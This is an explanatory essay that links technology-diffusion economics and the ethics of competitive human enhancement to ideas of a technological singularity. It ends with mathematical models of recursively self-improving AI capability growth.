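# The technological singularity and the end of gradual diffusion and human competition

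## How technologies spread and why people compete to enhance themselves

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast that ordinary expectations about society fail. Most accounts trace it to AI systems that help to build better AI systems. The idea bears on two fields that developed largely without it. Economists who study how technologies spread have found that new machines and methods usually take years or decades to pass from first use to general use. Philosophers who study human enhancement ask what happens when people use drugs, genes or implants to raise their own abilities, often to get ahead of others. A singularity would disrupt both the gradual spread of technology and the competition between people to enhance themselves.

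### The adoption curve

Diffusion is the economists' word for the spread of a technology from first use to general use. Plot the share of potential users who have taken up a technology, year by year, and the result is usually a stretched letter S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a long flattening as the last users come in. The standard formula for this shape is the logistic function:

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

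Here $P$ is the share of users at time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling that the share approaches, $b$ sets the speed, and $a$ moves the whole curve earlier or later. The slope is $bP(K-P)/K$, so growth depends both on how many people have adopted and on how many are still to adopt. While $P$ is much smaller than $K$, $(K-P)/K$ is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest when $P$ reaches $K/2$, and then it slows. Someone who has only the first few years of data can therefore easily mistake a logistic curve for an exponential one.

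The classic application is to maize. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the curve to 31 American states and 132 smaller districts. Hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more than the older varieties. For Iowa, Griliches estimated a ceiling of 1.00 (all corn land) and a speed of 1.02, with the curve crossing 10 percent about 4.3 years before 1940. With time counted from 1940, those figures make $a$ about 2.23. For 1935 the exponent term $a + bt$ is then 2.23 − 5.10 = −2.87, and $P = 1/(1 + e^{2.87})$, or about 5 percent. The same calculation for 1936 through 1940 gives 14, 30, 55, 77 and 90 percent. Iowa's farmers actually had 6 percent of their corn land under hybrids in 1935 and 90 percent in 1940. The curve summarizes the data very well, but the match is not a successful prediction, since Griliches chose the parameters to fit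 the data. He himself called the curves a summary device.

Alabama had a speed of 0.51 and a ceiling of 0.80, and it reached a tenth of that ceiling only around the end of 1947, after Iowa had nearly reached its own ceiling. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4 divided by the speed, $b$, or 4.3 years in Iowa and 8.6 in Alabama.

Griliches attributed most of the late start to supply. He called hybrid corn an "invention of a method of inventing" because breeders had to produce new hybrids for each locality. Good hybrids for the South hardly existed before the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most seed for the least effort. Griliches explained the speed of adoption by how much farmers stood to gain. Two measures of profitability, corn acres per farm and the yield before hybrids, accounted for about two thirds of the differences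 in speed between states.

Adoption still took years even where the gains were large. In Kansas, the estimated return on the extra cost of hybrid seed was 300 to 1,000 percent, yet the state's fitted speed of 0.45 implies that adoption took nearly ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. Griliches (1960) reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that farmers doubted the new seed was any good, and almost none of them planted all their corn land with it on the first try. They tried a small plot, waited for the harvest, and planted more the next year. A large advantage shortens this process because farmers need fewer trials to notice it.

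Rural sociologists had explained adoption by personality, education and social standing. When Griliches added an index of living standards to his comparison of states, it did not improve the explanation. He granted that such traits might well determine which individual farmers adopted first, and that poor people and poor corn land went together so closely that the data could hardly separate their effects. Under either explanation, better-off areas got the new seed earlier and adopted it faster, and Griliches warned that technological change might therefore widen regional income gaps.

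### Adoption lags across countries

Delays between countries are far longer. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given place or trade. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. An earlier version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), which found an average of 47 years, includes estimates for steam and motor ships. An American inventor patented a steamboat design in 1788, and the estimated adoption dates are 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

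Comin and Hobijn inferred those dates from how sharply each country's adoption curve bends. In their model, the use of a technology grows quickly just after it arrives and then settles to a steadier rate, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently. They estimated the general form of the curve from American data and applied it to the other countries. Of 1,278 pairs of country and technology, 836 gave results they judged plausible and precise. Most of the rest implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

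Newer technologies have spread faster. In the 2008 estimates, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention, and this trend began long before computers. The lowest figures may be too low, because the data stop in 2003 and a country needed more than ten yearly observations to be included, so a place that first went online in 2000 could hardly have entered the sample. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, with some series running to 2023, and found an average lag of 41 years.

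| Technology | Invented | Mean lag in years, Comin and Hobijn (2008) | Mean lag in years, Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | – | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | – | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | – | 7 |
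| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | 2 |

Solar power and electric cars are strong exceptions to the trend. Both had working versions decades before they were cheap enough for many buyers, so recent inventions aren't always adopted quickly. The mobile figures slightly overstate adoption of the newest technologies, since they count everyone within reach of a signal, including people who don't use it.

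Countries also differ in how much they use a technology after it arrives. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the logistic curve stops fitting once one measures how heavily people use a technology as well as how many have it. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how extensively they eventually use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do.

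Comin and Hobijn attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries to these delays. In their model, the leading economy's income per head grows about 2 percent a year, and a country that adopts everything $D$ years later than the leader has $e^{-0.02D}$ times the leader's income per head. Ten extra years of lag therefore lower a country's income per head by 18 percent.

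### What the models hold fixed

The logistic formula treats $K$ and $b$ as constants, which assumes that the technology stays the same while people adopt it. Griliches knew this was a simplification. Newer hybrids kept replacing older ones, and he noted that better hybrids would raise the ceiling. *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models* (Knudson, 1991) relaxed the assumption for semi-dwarf wheat in the United States. Its model allowed the ceiling to move, the technology to improve and farmers to stop using it, and it fit the data better. So economists can model a technology that changes as it spreads, at least when it changes no faster than wheat varieties do.

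The models also have people deciding whether to adopt. Griliches's farmers weigh yields against the price of seed. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a potential producer compares the fixed cost of adopting a new production method with the profits it should earn, and waits if the cost is too high. New methods arrive at a steady rate that does not depend on what adopters do.

Learning also takes time. Fink and colleagues note that before a breakthrough brings benefits, users have to acquire skills, someone has to build infrastructure such as roads and filling stations, and firms have to reorganise. The formula has no separate terms for these steps. It combines their effects in $b$, which economists estimate from historical data. Looking back on the corn study, Griliches described time in the logistic curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that the model takes its pace as given and does not explain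 it.

### Enhancement and the race for position

Some technologies change the person who adopts them. Human enhancement means using drugs, genes, implants or similar means to raise a person's capacities above the normal level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (Moseley and Juengst, revised 2025) defines the standard usage as biomedical interventions that go beyond what a person needs to restore or sustain health. Steroids that return an allergic person's breathing to normal are therapy, while a stimulant that lets a healthy student work through the night is enhancement. The same drug can be either, depending on who takes it and why.

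Douglas (2013), in *Enhancement, Biomedical*, names cosmetic surgery and doping in sport as the best-established kinds of biomedical enhancement, but says most scientific and ethical attention goes to extending life, improving mood and sharpening thinking. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2021) discusses ways to improve thinking, including stimulant drugs, magnetic stimulation of the brain through the skull, brain-computer interfaces and genetic modification. Some of these are still largely prospects. The article also reports a common argument for cognitive enhancement, which is that countries should draw on every mental resource they have because global competition is intensifying, and that individuals with greater cognitive capacity may earn more.

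Whether that argument works depends on what kind of good an enhancement provides. The value of a positional good depends on having more of it than others do. For example, one person in a standing crowd who grows ten centimetres gets a better view of the stage, but if everyone grows ten centimetres, no one sees better than before. An absolute good, such as freedom from disease, is worth having however many other people have it. Immunity to influenza is just as valuable to a woman if her neighbours are also immune, and they are less likely to infect her children.

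Most enhancements provide both kinds of good. A better memory helps a student beat other applicants to a place at medical school, which is a positional gain. It later helps them remember which drugs interact, which benefits patients regardless of how much other doctors remember. Even height has a non-positional benefit, since it lets people reach high shelves. It is therefore more accurate to classify each benefit of an enhancement as positional or non-positional than to classify the enhancement as a whole.

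The positional part creates what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equally good applicants compete for one job that is worth 100 to either of them, and a pill makes whoever takes it the clear favourite, at a loss of 20 from its price and side effects. If neither takes it, each has an even chance, worth 50. If only one does, that applicant gets the job and ends up with 80, and the other gets nothing. If both do, the odds are even again but each has lost 20, which leaves them with 30. Each applicant therefore does better by taking the pill, whether the rival abstains (80 against 50) or takes it too (30 against 0). Two sensible applicants will both take it, and both will end up worse off than if neither had.

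The conclusion depends on the numbers. If the pill also has an absolute benefit, such as better concentration that the taker would value at 25 even on a desert island, each applicant ends up with 55 when both take it. Neither gains an advantage over the other, but both are better off than if neither had taken it, so a ban would hurt them. They end up worse off only when the absolute benefit is smaller than the cost. Much of the disagreement about enhancement in competitive settings is about whether the absolute benefit of a given drug or implant exceeds its cost. Cognitive enhancement can also benefit other people, such as the patients of a sharper surgeon, and those benefits count too.

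Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, calls competitive disadvantage to the unenhanced probably the most frequently mentioned harm of enhancement, and notes that writers often cite it in support of restrictions. Sport is the standard example, and the familiar remedy there is for competitors to recognize that they are in a trap and agree on rules against doping. Such rules take years to negotiate and enforce. The disadvantage can also end through diffusion, once everyone has the enhancement. How long early users stay ahead depends on how quickly others catch up, and Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, bases an argument about an "enhanced rat race" on the continual arrival of better enhancements.

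### The pace that both pictures need

Both pictures assume that change is slow enough for people to respond to it. A corn farmer gets one harvest a year, so a trial plot gives one result a year. That result is useful because the seed on sale next spring will be much like the seed just tested. If seed companies replaced every variety each month with one twice as good, last year's trial would be little help in choosing what to plant, and there would be no single product for an adoption curve to describe.

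Being late also costs a country more income when the leader grows faster. In Comin and Hobijn's formula, a country $D$ years behind has $e^{-0.02D}$ times the leader's income if the leader grows at 2 percent a year, so a ten-year lag leaves it 18 percent poorer. If the leader grew at 20 percent a year, the same lag would leave it 86 percent poorer, and it would have to cut the lag to one year to keep the gap at 18 percent. Applying the formula to such rapid growth goes well beyond the data behind it, and a country under that much pressure would probably adopt technologies faster than it does today. A person choosing an enhancement faces a similar calculation. Ten years of treatment and training may be a good investment if the competition at the end is roughly what it is now.

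## The enhanced rat race and the pace of progress it needs

A new laptop is surpassed by a better one within months. Sparrow asks what life would be like if enhancements to bodies and brains also became outdated, so that one that put someone ahead at 20 left them behind at 30. He calls such a society an enhanced rat race, and argues that people might reasonably prefer that some enhancements never became available. *Yesterday's child* (Sparrow, 2019) applied the argument to gene editing.

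The argument assumes that enhancements keep improving quickly and that people cannot update many of the ones they already have. Each cohort of enhanced people would therefore lose out to the next in the competition for jobs, power and standing. This loss could outweigh the enhancement's benefits to them, and no one could escape it by acting alone, so it might be rational for everyone to agree on a ban.

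### A premise borrowed from enthusiasts

Sparrow assumes that enhancements will improve at about the pace of consumer electronics. A state-of-the-art enhancement would look clunky after five years and embarrassingly out of date after ten, by which time it might also have stopped working because companies no longer supported it.

Sparrow takes the premise of rapid progress from the people he is arguing against, though he has doubts about it himself. Traits such as intelligence and life expectancy depend on many genes and on the environment, and scientists know little about which genes to change. Sparrow points out that genetic enhancement is therefore an urgent topic only if the science advances rapidly. Anyone who expects enhanced children within a couple of decades has already accepted rapid progress, and he wants to show them what else follows from it.

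### Enhancements that people can have only once

Some enhancements are easy to replace. A person whose strength comes from a powered exoskeleton can buy a better one, and someone who takes a drug to need less sleep can often switch to a newer drug.

Editing an adult's genes changes only the cells that the new gene enters, while editing an early embryo can affect the whole body as it develops. Sparrow concludes that meaningful genetic enhancement will probably require editing embryos. *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing* argues that choosing among embryos keeps a child within the normal human range, but that editing could change many genes at once, add genes that would not occur naturally and take a child beyond that range. Because each person is an embryo only once, a child conceived in 2030 keeps that year's edits for life, while children conceived in 2035 and 2040 get better ones.

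Implants may have a similar problem because the brain has to learn to use them, as it does with the signals from a cochlear implant, which gives deaf people a form of hearing. Young brains adapt more easily, so audiologists recommend implanting children who are born deaf as early as possible. If an implant for memory or calculation needed the same early training, an adult could not start again with a newer model. Surgery on adults can also rule out later options, since it removes tissue, leaves scars and may damage the nerves the next device would need. Even a drug can be hard to replace if it causes dependence and is unsafe to combine with its successor.

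The case is weaker for implants than for embryos. Sparrow himself doubts that many people would accept an implant that surgeons could not safely replace, especially if a portable device did nearly the same job. Manufacturers would then have a strong reason to make implants replaceable, but they have no comparable way to do this for embryo edits.

Cost is a further obstacle. In electronics, the price of a given feature falls while the price of the newest model stays about the same. If enhancements follow the same pattern, a person who spends their savings on the best one available in one year may never again be able to afford the best. Public funding would not easily solve this, because a government that wanted to keep its citizens up to date would have to buy new enhancements for the whole population every few years.

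### What falling behind would cost

People today are at the peak of their powers relative to others for perhaps 20 to 30 years. Sparrow expects an enhanced rat race to shorten that period to two or three years in a person's early twenties. Employers would compete for the newest cohort and lose interest in older ones, and the date of a person's enhancement would become a new source of inequality, alongside class, sex and race. Some people would be worse off than if they had never been enhanced. His example is someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet, and whose implant then fails because its maker has gone out of business.

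He also expects regret and envy. People who will live to 110 may resent those who will live to 150, and may spend decades wishing they or their parents had waited. Parents would never find the right moment to conceive, because waiting another year would always give the child better genes.

These costs fall even on people who did not enhance themselves to get ahead of others. A woman may choose a better memory just because she enjoys remembering things, but she will still have to compete for work with younger people whose memories are better than hers. Sparrow therefore thinks his argument applies to more than the enhancements people seek as positional goods.

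Sparrow's claim that people would spend many more years behind than ahead does not hold in every case. If every cohort is the same size, everyone works from 20 to 60, and newer enhancements always beat older ones, a worker starts out ahead of everyone, is in the middle at 40 and finishes last. Over a whole career, each cohort gets the same share of the good jobs as it would have had without enhancement, but it gets most of them early. The harm must therefore come from something else, such as the frantic competition during a short peak or the experience of a long decline. Sparrow cites evidence that people find being below others more distressing than they find being above them pleasant. If so, a life split evenly between the two would be worse than a life spent level with everyone else.

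### The case for a ban

When the pill's absolute benefit was large enough, the two job applicants each ended up with 55 if both took it, against 50 if neither did. Now suppose that better pills keep arriving, that nobody can switch to a newer one, and that an early peak followed by a long decline leaves each person worse off by 10. Both applicants then end up with 45, less than the 50 they would have had in a world without the pills, even though each pill does more good than harm. Neither would gain by refusing the pill, because rivals and later cohorts would still take it.

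Sparrow concludes that citizens could rationally vote to ban such enhancements even though each would rationally buy one if it were on sale. He does not argue that any particular enhancement should be illegal, and in 2019 he again offered no overall verdict on genetic enhancement.

Sparrow disputes the common objection that nobody can stop a technology that gives its users an advantage, arguing that societies have often failed to develop things their science made possible. Governments choose which research to fund, and they already license the surgeons, doctors and pharmacists who would have to provide many enhancements. But these controls mostly apply within one country. Limiting enhancement among people who compete for work across borders would also require governments to agree with each other, which takes time.

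### Three speeds

The argument works only if progress is fast enough. The table gives the gap between an average child from the first cohort of edited embryos and an average child from a later one, in an ability that a test can measure. It assumes that an embryo edit sets a child's level for life and that each year's edits are better than the last. The gap is measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people are spread around the average. About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

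| Improvement in the edits each year | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 at first, then doubling every year | 3.1 | 102 | about 105,000 |

At the slowest speed, hardly anyone would notice. An average person from the first cohort would outperform 46 percent of people ten years younger and 34 percent of people forty years younger. Experience could easily make up the difference. Sparrow accepts that his argument fails here, since every generation already gives way to the next at roughly this pace.

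At 0.1 standard deviations a year, the same person would outperform only 16 percent of people ten years younger and about 2 percent of people twenty years younger. This is close to the society that worries him. He says people might accept enhancement if they could enjoy it for three or four decades before falling behind. He gives no such figures, but if we assume that people stop being competitive once they are a full standard deviation behind, this corresponds to a gain of about 0.03 a year. A peak of only two or three years would require 0.3 to 0.5 a year, several times the middle speed in the table. His argument therefore applies to a fairly wide range of speeds, but its most dramatic version requires very fast progress.

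With yearly doubling, the gap after ten years is the sum of ten gains:

$$0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + \dots + 51.2 = 0.1\,(2^{10} - 1) = 102.3$$

It is hard to say what a gap of 100 standard deviations means, because a standard deviation describes how much the members of a group differ from one another. After six years the gap is 6.3, which is about how far above average one would expect the highest scorer among eight billion people to be. Beyond that there is no one to compare with, so we cannot say anything definite about what a person with a higher score could do. In men's height, where a standard deviation is about 7 centimetres, a gap of 100 would be 7 metres. Sparrow notes that any biological organism has limits, so embryo editing could not follow this path for long. Any ability that did improve at such a rate would almost certainly belong to a machine.

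The incentive behind the race would also weaken. In the earlier example, the pill raised an applicant's expected winnings by 50 and cost 20. If a better pill arrived so soon that the advantage lasted only a tenth as long, the gain would be 5, and nobody would pay 20 just to get ahead, though people might still want the pill's absolute benefit. So the rat race needs progress fast enough to make people obsolete within a career, but slow enough that a temporary lead is worth paying for.

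### Reasons for doubting a singularity

Sparrow explicitly assumes that progress will not lead to a singularity. The argument for a singularity that he has in mind starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Proponents of the argument extend this trend to technology in general and conclude that change will eventually become effectively infinitely fast.

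He objects that trends end. By the same reasoning, a philosopher living during the nearly 300 years of peace under China's Ming dynasty could have predicted a future without war. Chips are also a convenient example, because cancer survival, the discovery of antibiotics, fusion power and the speed of software had not improved exponentially. He adds that engineers, computer scientists and entrepreneurs predicted a singularity far more often than historians or economists did. His last complaint is that once people assume future technology can do almost anything, they can dismiss any worry about enhancement by imagining a technology that solves it.

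The Ming example is a good answer to someone who simply extends a curve. It is weaker against an argument based on a cause of acceleration, such as AI systems that do the research behind better AI systems. On that account, progress speeds up only once AI does much of the research, so we would expect decades of slow progress on antibiotics or fusion before then. What the believers do for a living is weak evidence either way. The complaint about method is a good reason to leave the singularity out of an article on enhancement, but it doesn't make a singularity less likely. In 2019 Sparrow mentioned that research builds on earlier research and that more scientists are at work than ever before, which both favour faster progress, but he remained sceptical of claims about exponential progress.

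### Would genetic progress be slow?

Schaefer (2019), in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, argues that genetic enhancement, if it happens at all, will be too slow to make anyone obsolete. Intelligence and longevity involve thousands of genetic interactions, so editing one gene will make little difference. A large gain would require what he calls polygenic editing, which means changing many genes in one embryo. Researchers would not know whether the edits had worked until the child grew up, and by then they might also have found effects on other traits.

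Schaefer illustrates the problem with Lulu and Nana, the twins born in China in 2018 after the scientist He Jiankui edited their DNA. He Jiankui aimed to make them immune to HIV, but scientists have linked the targeted change to greater susceptibility to West Nile virus. With trade-offs like this, people may disagree about which of two sets of edits is better, and it would be hard to rank whole generations. Schaefer expects small, single-gene improvements, such as editing a gene that accounts for a tiny part of the variation in IQ.

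The delay in seeing results seems to me the strongest part of this reply.

If developers had to wait twenty years for the results of each round of edits, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations a year would require each round to add two standard deviations. They could save time by predicting the effects of edits from the genomes of living people, but those data reveal little about gene combinations that no living person has. The delay does not refute Sparrow's argument, because he claims only that people would become obsolete if progress were rapid. The delay also applies only to changes whose effects take a childhood to appear. Engineers can test a new computer program or external device much sooner.

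### Would a ban make people better off?

Savulescu, in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, accepts rapid progress for the sake of argument but objects to banning gene editing to prevent obsolescence. Suppose that people now live to 80, that editing could let the next generation live to 160, and that the generation after that could live to 320. A ban would keep everyone at 80. Savulescu says he would be furious to lose 80 good years merely because other people could have had another 240. He thinks it is wrong to make everyone equal by holding some people back. He traces much of the problem to envy, and would rather reduce envy through education, or perhaps moral enhancement, than stop people from living longer.

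Savulescu also answers the regret about timing. If parents edit an embryo now, they might have a son, Jonny, who will live to 160. If they waited ten years, they would use a different egg and sperm and might have a daughter, Wilma, who would live to 320. Jonny can't complain that his parents should have waited, because then he would never have existed. He could complain only if they could have frozen the same embryo and edited it ten years later, so Savulescu suggests a law against freezing embryos for long periods.

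Longevity is a favourable example for Savulescu, because extra years of healthy life are worth having however long other people live. The objection is much weaker for an enhancement whose main benefit is winning a job that someone else would otherwise get. Although Jonny has no complaint about the date of his conception, he still has to compete with Wilma for work. Savulescu's broader answer is that governments can choose policies that treat people as equals and distribute enhancements fairly. He mentions other commentators' proposals for an enhancement tax and laws that protect equal treatment. Such policies could make falling behind far less harmful, if governments can introduce them before the next cohort arrives.

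### From enhanced people to machines

In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, Danaher questions the focus on genes. Other people's enhancements are only one way a person's abilities can become obsolete, and he considers robotics and AI a more immediate and credible threat. Machines had already displaced people from much agricultural, manufacturing and routine clerical work, and were moving into medical diagnosis, legal research and financial trading. Some people might seek enhancement to stay competitive with machines, but Danaher doubts this would work because enhancement technologies were still basic and not improving rapidly.

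In the original version of the rat race, everyone is stuck with old abilities sooner or later, but each cohort leads for a time. The owner of a computer program, however, can replace it whenever a better version appears. If people with one-time enhancements had to compete with such programs, even the newest cohort might never be ahead.

Combined with the idea of a singularity, this suggests a larger argument. What follows is a reconstruction, which neither Sparrow nor Danaher states in this form:

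1. AI research feeds on itself, because AI systems help to build better AI systems.
2. The resulting gains come faster than people can adapt through training, enhancement or new rules.
3. New capabilities go into use without the usual adoption lag.
4. Machine ability, and no longer human ability, then decides outcomes.

Each premise could fail while the others hold. AI research might speed itself up and still run into diminishing returns, leaving people time to adjust. Laboratories might have very capable systems that hospitals and courts take decades to adopt, as farmers and governments did with earlier technologies. The fourth premise could fail even if machines outperform people. Motorcycles have been faster than sprinters for over a century, but doping still helps a sprinter win because only people compete in the race. Human differences might even matter more for a while, if people with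 better memories or judgement got much more out of the same AI system.

If all four premises are true, two different conclusions might seem to follow. One is that enhancement stops giving people a competitive advantage. Suppose that software drafts contracts better and more cheaply than any lawyer, enhanced or not. A lawyer with an enhanced memory is then no more likely to get that work than one without it, so the competitive reason for the enhancement disappears. The lawyer may still value the enhanced memory for its absolute benefits.

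The other conclusion, that competition itself ends, is much stronger and does not follow from the four premises alone. It also requires people to stop wanting things only some of them can have. Two lawyers who have lost their work to the same software may still both want the only house on a lake, and savings or political connections could decide who gets it.

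## What a technological singularity is

The four premises describe one kind of singularity, in which AI research speeds itself up. Writers have also used the word in many other ways. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of such predictions, reports that Anders Sandberg's 2013 survey identified nine overlapping theories. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) lists disagreements about what would cause a singularity, how long it would take, and whether it would be an event or a period, and treats them as reasons to doubt that the notion is coherent. Five of the meanings bear on diffusion and competition, and each conflicts with a different assumption.

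### Five meanings

Accounts of the singularity usually start with Ulam's 1958 obituary, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how fast technology and human life were changing. The acceleration seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave no date or cause, and his sentence leaves open which of the two mathematicians chose the word "singularity". In his own 1955 Fortune article, *Can We Survive Technology*, von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution had stayed safe because it could keep expanding over new territory, and he worried that it had now run out of room.

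Economists who study the diffusion of technology assume, usually without saying so, that society stays recognisable while a technology spreads. A break in human affairs would undermine that assumption. Griliches could fit a curve to the spread of hybrid corn because farms, seed dealers and a market for corn still existed at the end of the process. Human competition depends on similar continuity, since two applicants can compete for a job only if it still exists when one of them is chosen.

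In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

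His argument has a gap, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller margin. If the gains were 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the machines would get better forever but never gain more than 2 in total. If the explosion did happen, though, the technology that people adopt would itself invent new methods. This would break the assumption in Comin and Hobijn's model that new methods arrive at a steady rate, whatever adopters do. People would also face stronger competition from machines than from one another.

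The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who first wrote about a coming singularity in 1983, saw its central feature as the impossibility of predicting what would follow it. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Once it happened, people would have to discard their old models of the world. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their most careful extrapolations kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

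Vinge thought a singularity required superhuman intelligence, not just fast progress. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is roughly what happens when invention outruns diffusion. His version undermines every decision that depends on a forecast, including the farmer's trial plot and the student's ten-year training. In his account, competition continues up to the singularity and causes it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first. Sparrow's view that societies can and do leave technologies undeveloped is a direct reply to this argument, though he was writing about enhancement.

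In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that the rate of progress doubles about every decade because each stage of technology provides the tools for the next and success attracts more money. He extrapolated this trend to conclude that 25 years would bring as much progress as a century at the 2001 rate, and that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years' worth. Those totals are right if progress throughout each decade runs at the rate reached at its end (for the first 25 years, 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100). If the rate doubles smoothly, the totals are about 67 and 14,800 years, though he also expected the doubling itself to speed up.

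In answer to Sparrow's complaint that trends end, Kurzweil grants that each method runs out but says another has always replaced it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. By his figures, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. This record is long but covers only one favourable technology. His account conflicts with the logistic formula's assumption that a technology stays the same while people adopt it.

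In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period of very rapid change. He held that growth rates would stay finite, though the change would look like a rupture to people without enhancements. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh gives Kurzweil's date for the singularity as about 2045. He writes that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one, and that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth.

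A mathematical singularity is growth that would pass every finite level before some fixed date. The simplest case is the curve $1/(t^* - t)$, where $t^*$ is the date. Under this kind of growth, no finite speed of catching up is fast enough. Suppose a leading country's capability follows this curve and a follower is always one year behind. A year before $t^*$ the follower has half the leader's capability, a month before it has a thirteenth, and a day before it has 1/366. Under exponential growth, a follower with the same one-year lag would always have the same fraction of the leader's capability.

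### The growth equation

Most models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that links how fast AI capability is growing to how much of it there already is:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is capability, $k$ is a constant, and the exponent $r$ sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $kA^{r-1}$. If $r$ is below 1, the percentage rate falls as capability rises. With $r = 1/2$, for instance, capability grows with the square of time, faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. If $r$ is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If $r$ is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and capability reaches a mathematical singularity.

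The case $r = 2$ is easy to solve. Rearranging the equation gives $dA/A^2 = k\,dt$, and integrating from a starting level $A_0$ gives $1/A_0 - 1/A = kt$, so that

$$A(t) = \frac{A_0}{1 - kA_0t}$$

The denominator reaches zero at $t^* = 1/(kA_0)$. If capability starts at 1 and $k$ is 0.25, capability initially grows at 25 percent a year. It reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three years and 8 after three and a half, and passes every finite level before the end of year four.

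For any $r$ above 1, the date is $t^* = A_0^{1-r}/(k(r-1))$. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, show that this is the latest possible date if capability grows at least as fast as the equation requires. The date is very sensitive to $r$. With the same start, an exponent of 1.1 puts the singularity 40 years away and an exponent of 1.01 puts it 400 years away. So proof that $r$ exceeds 1 would not, by itself, be a reason to expect fast change soon.

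An exponent above 1 may look like a strange thing to assume, since research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how it can come out of a standard economic model that includes this problem:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

In this model $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is its productivity. The exponent $\lambda$, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and $\beta$ allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, $A$ grows more slowly than exponentially. But if AI does all the research and $A$ measures how efficiently it uses its computers, doubling $A$ lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. The exponent on $A$ then becomes $1 + \lambda - \beta$, which is above 1 whenever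 $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

Estimates for AI research usually give the returns to research, $\lambda/\beta$, instead of the exponent. Economists also call this ratio $r$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the exponent is 1.25 and the returns to research are 2. The two numbers always fall on the same side of 1. Ord adds that the model describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

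### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the equation $dA/dt = kA^r$, any growth that eventually outruns every exponential also produces a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of $A$. He replaces $kA^r$ with an arbitrary function $f(A)$ and asks how long capability takes to climb to infinity. At level $A$, a small gain $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, so the whole climb takes

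$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If $f(A)$ is always positive, there is a singularity exactly when this total is finite. A curve can become extremely steep without having one.

His main example is $f(A) = A\log A$. Growth is super-exponential because the percentage growth rate, $\log A$, rises without limit. Yet $A$ never becomes infinite at any finite date. If $B$ is the natural logarithm of $A$, then $B$ increases at a rate equal to $B$ itself, so it grows exponentially. $B$ is therefore finite at every date, and so is $A$. Capability squares at regular intervals, going for example from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

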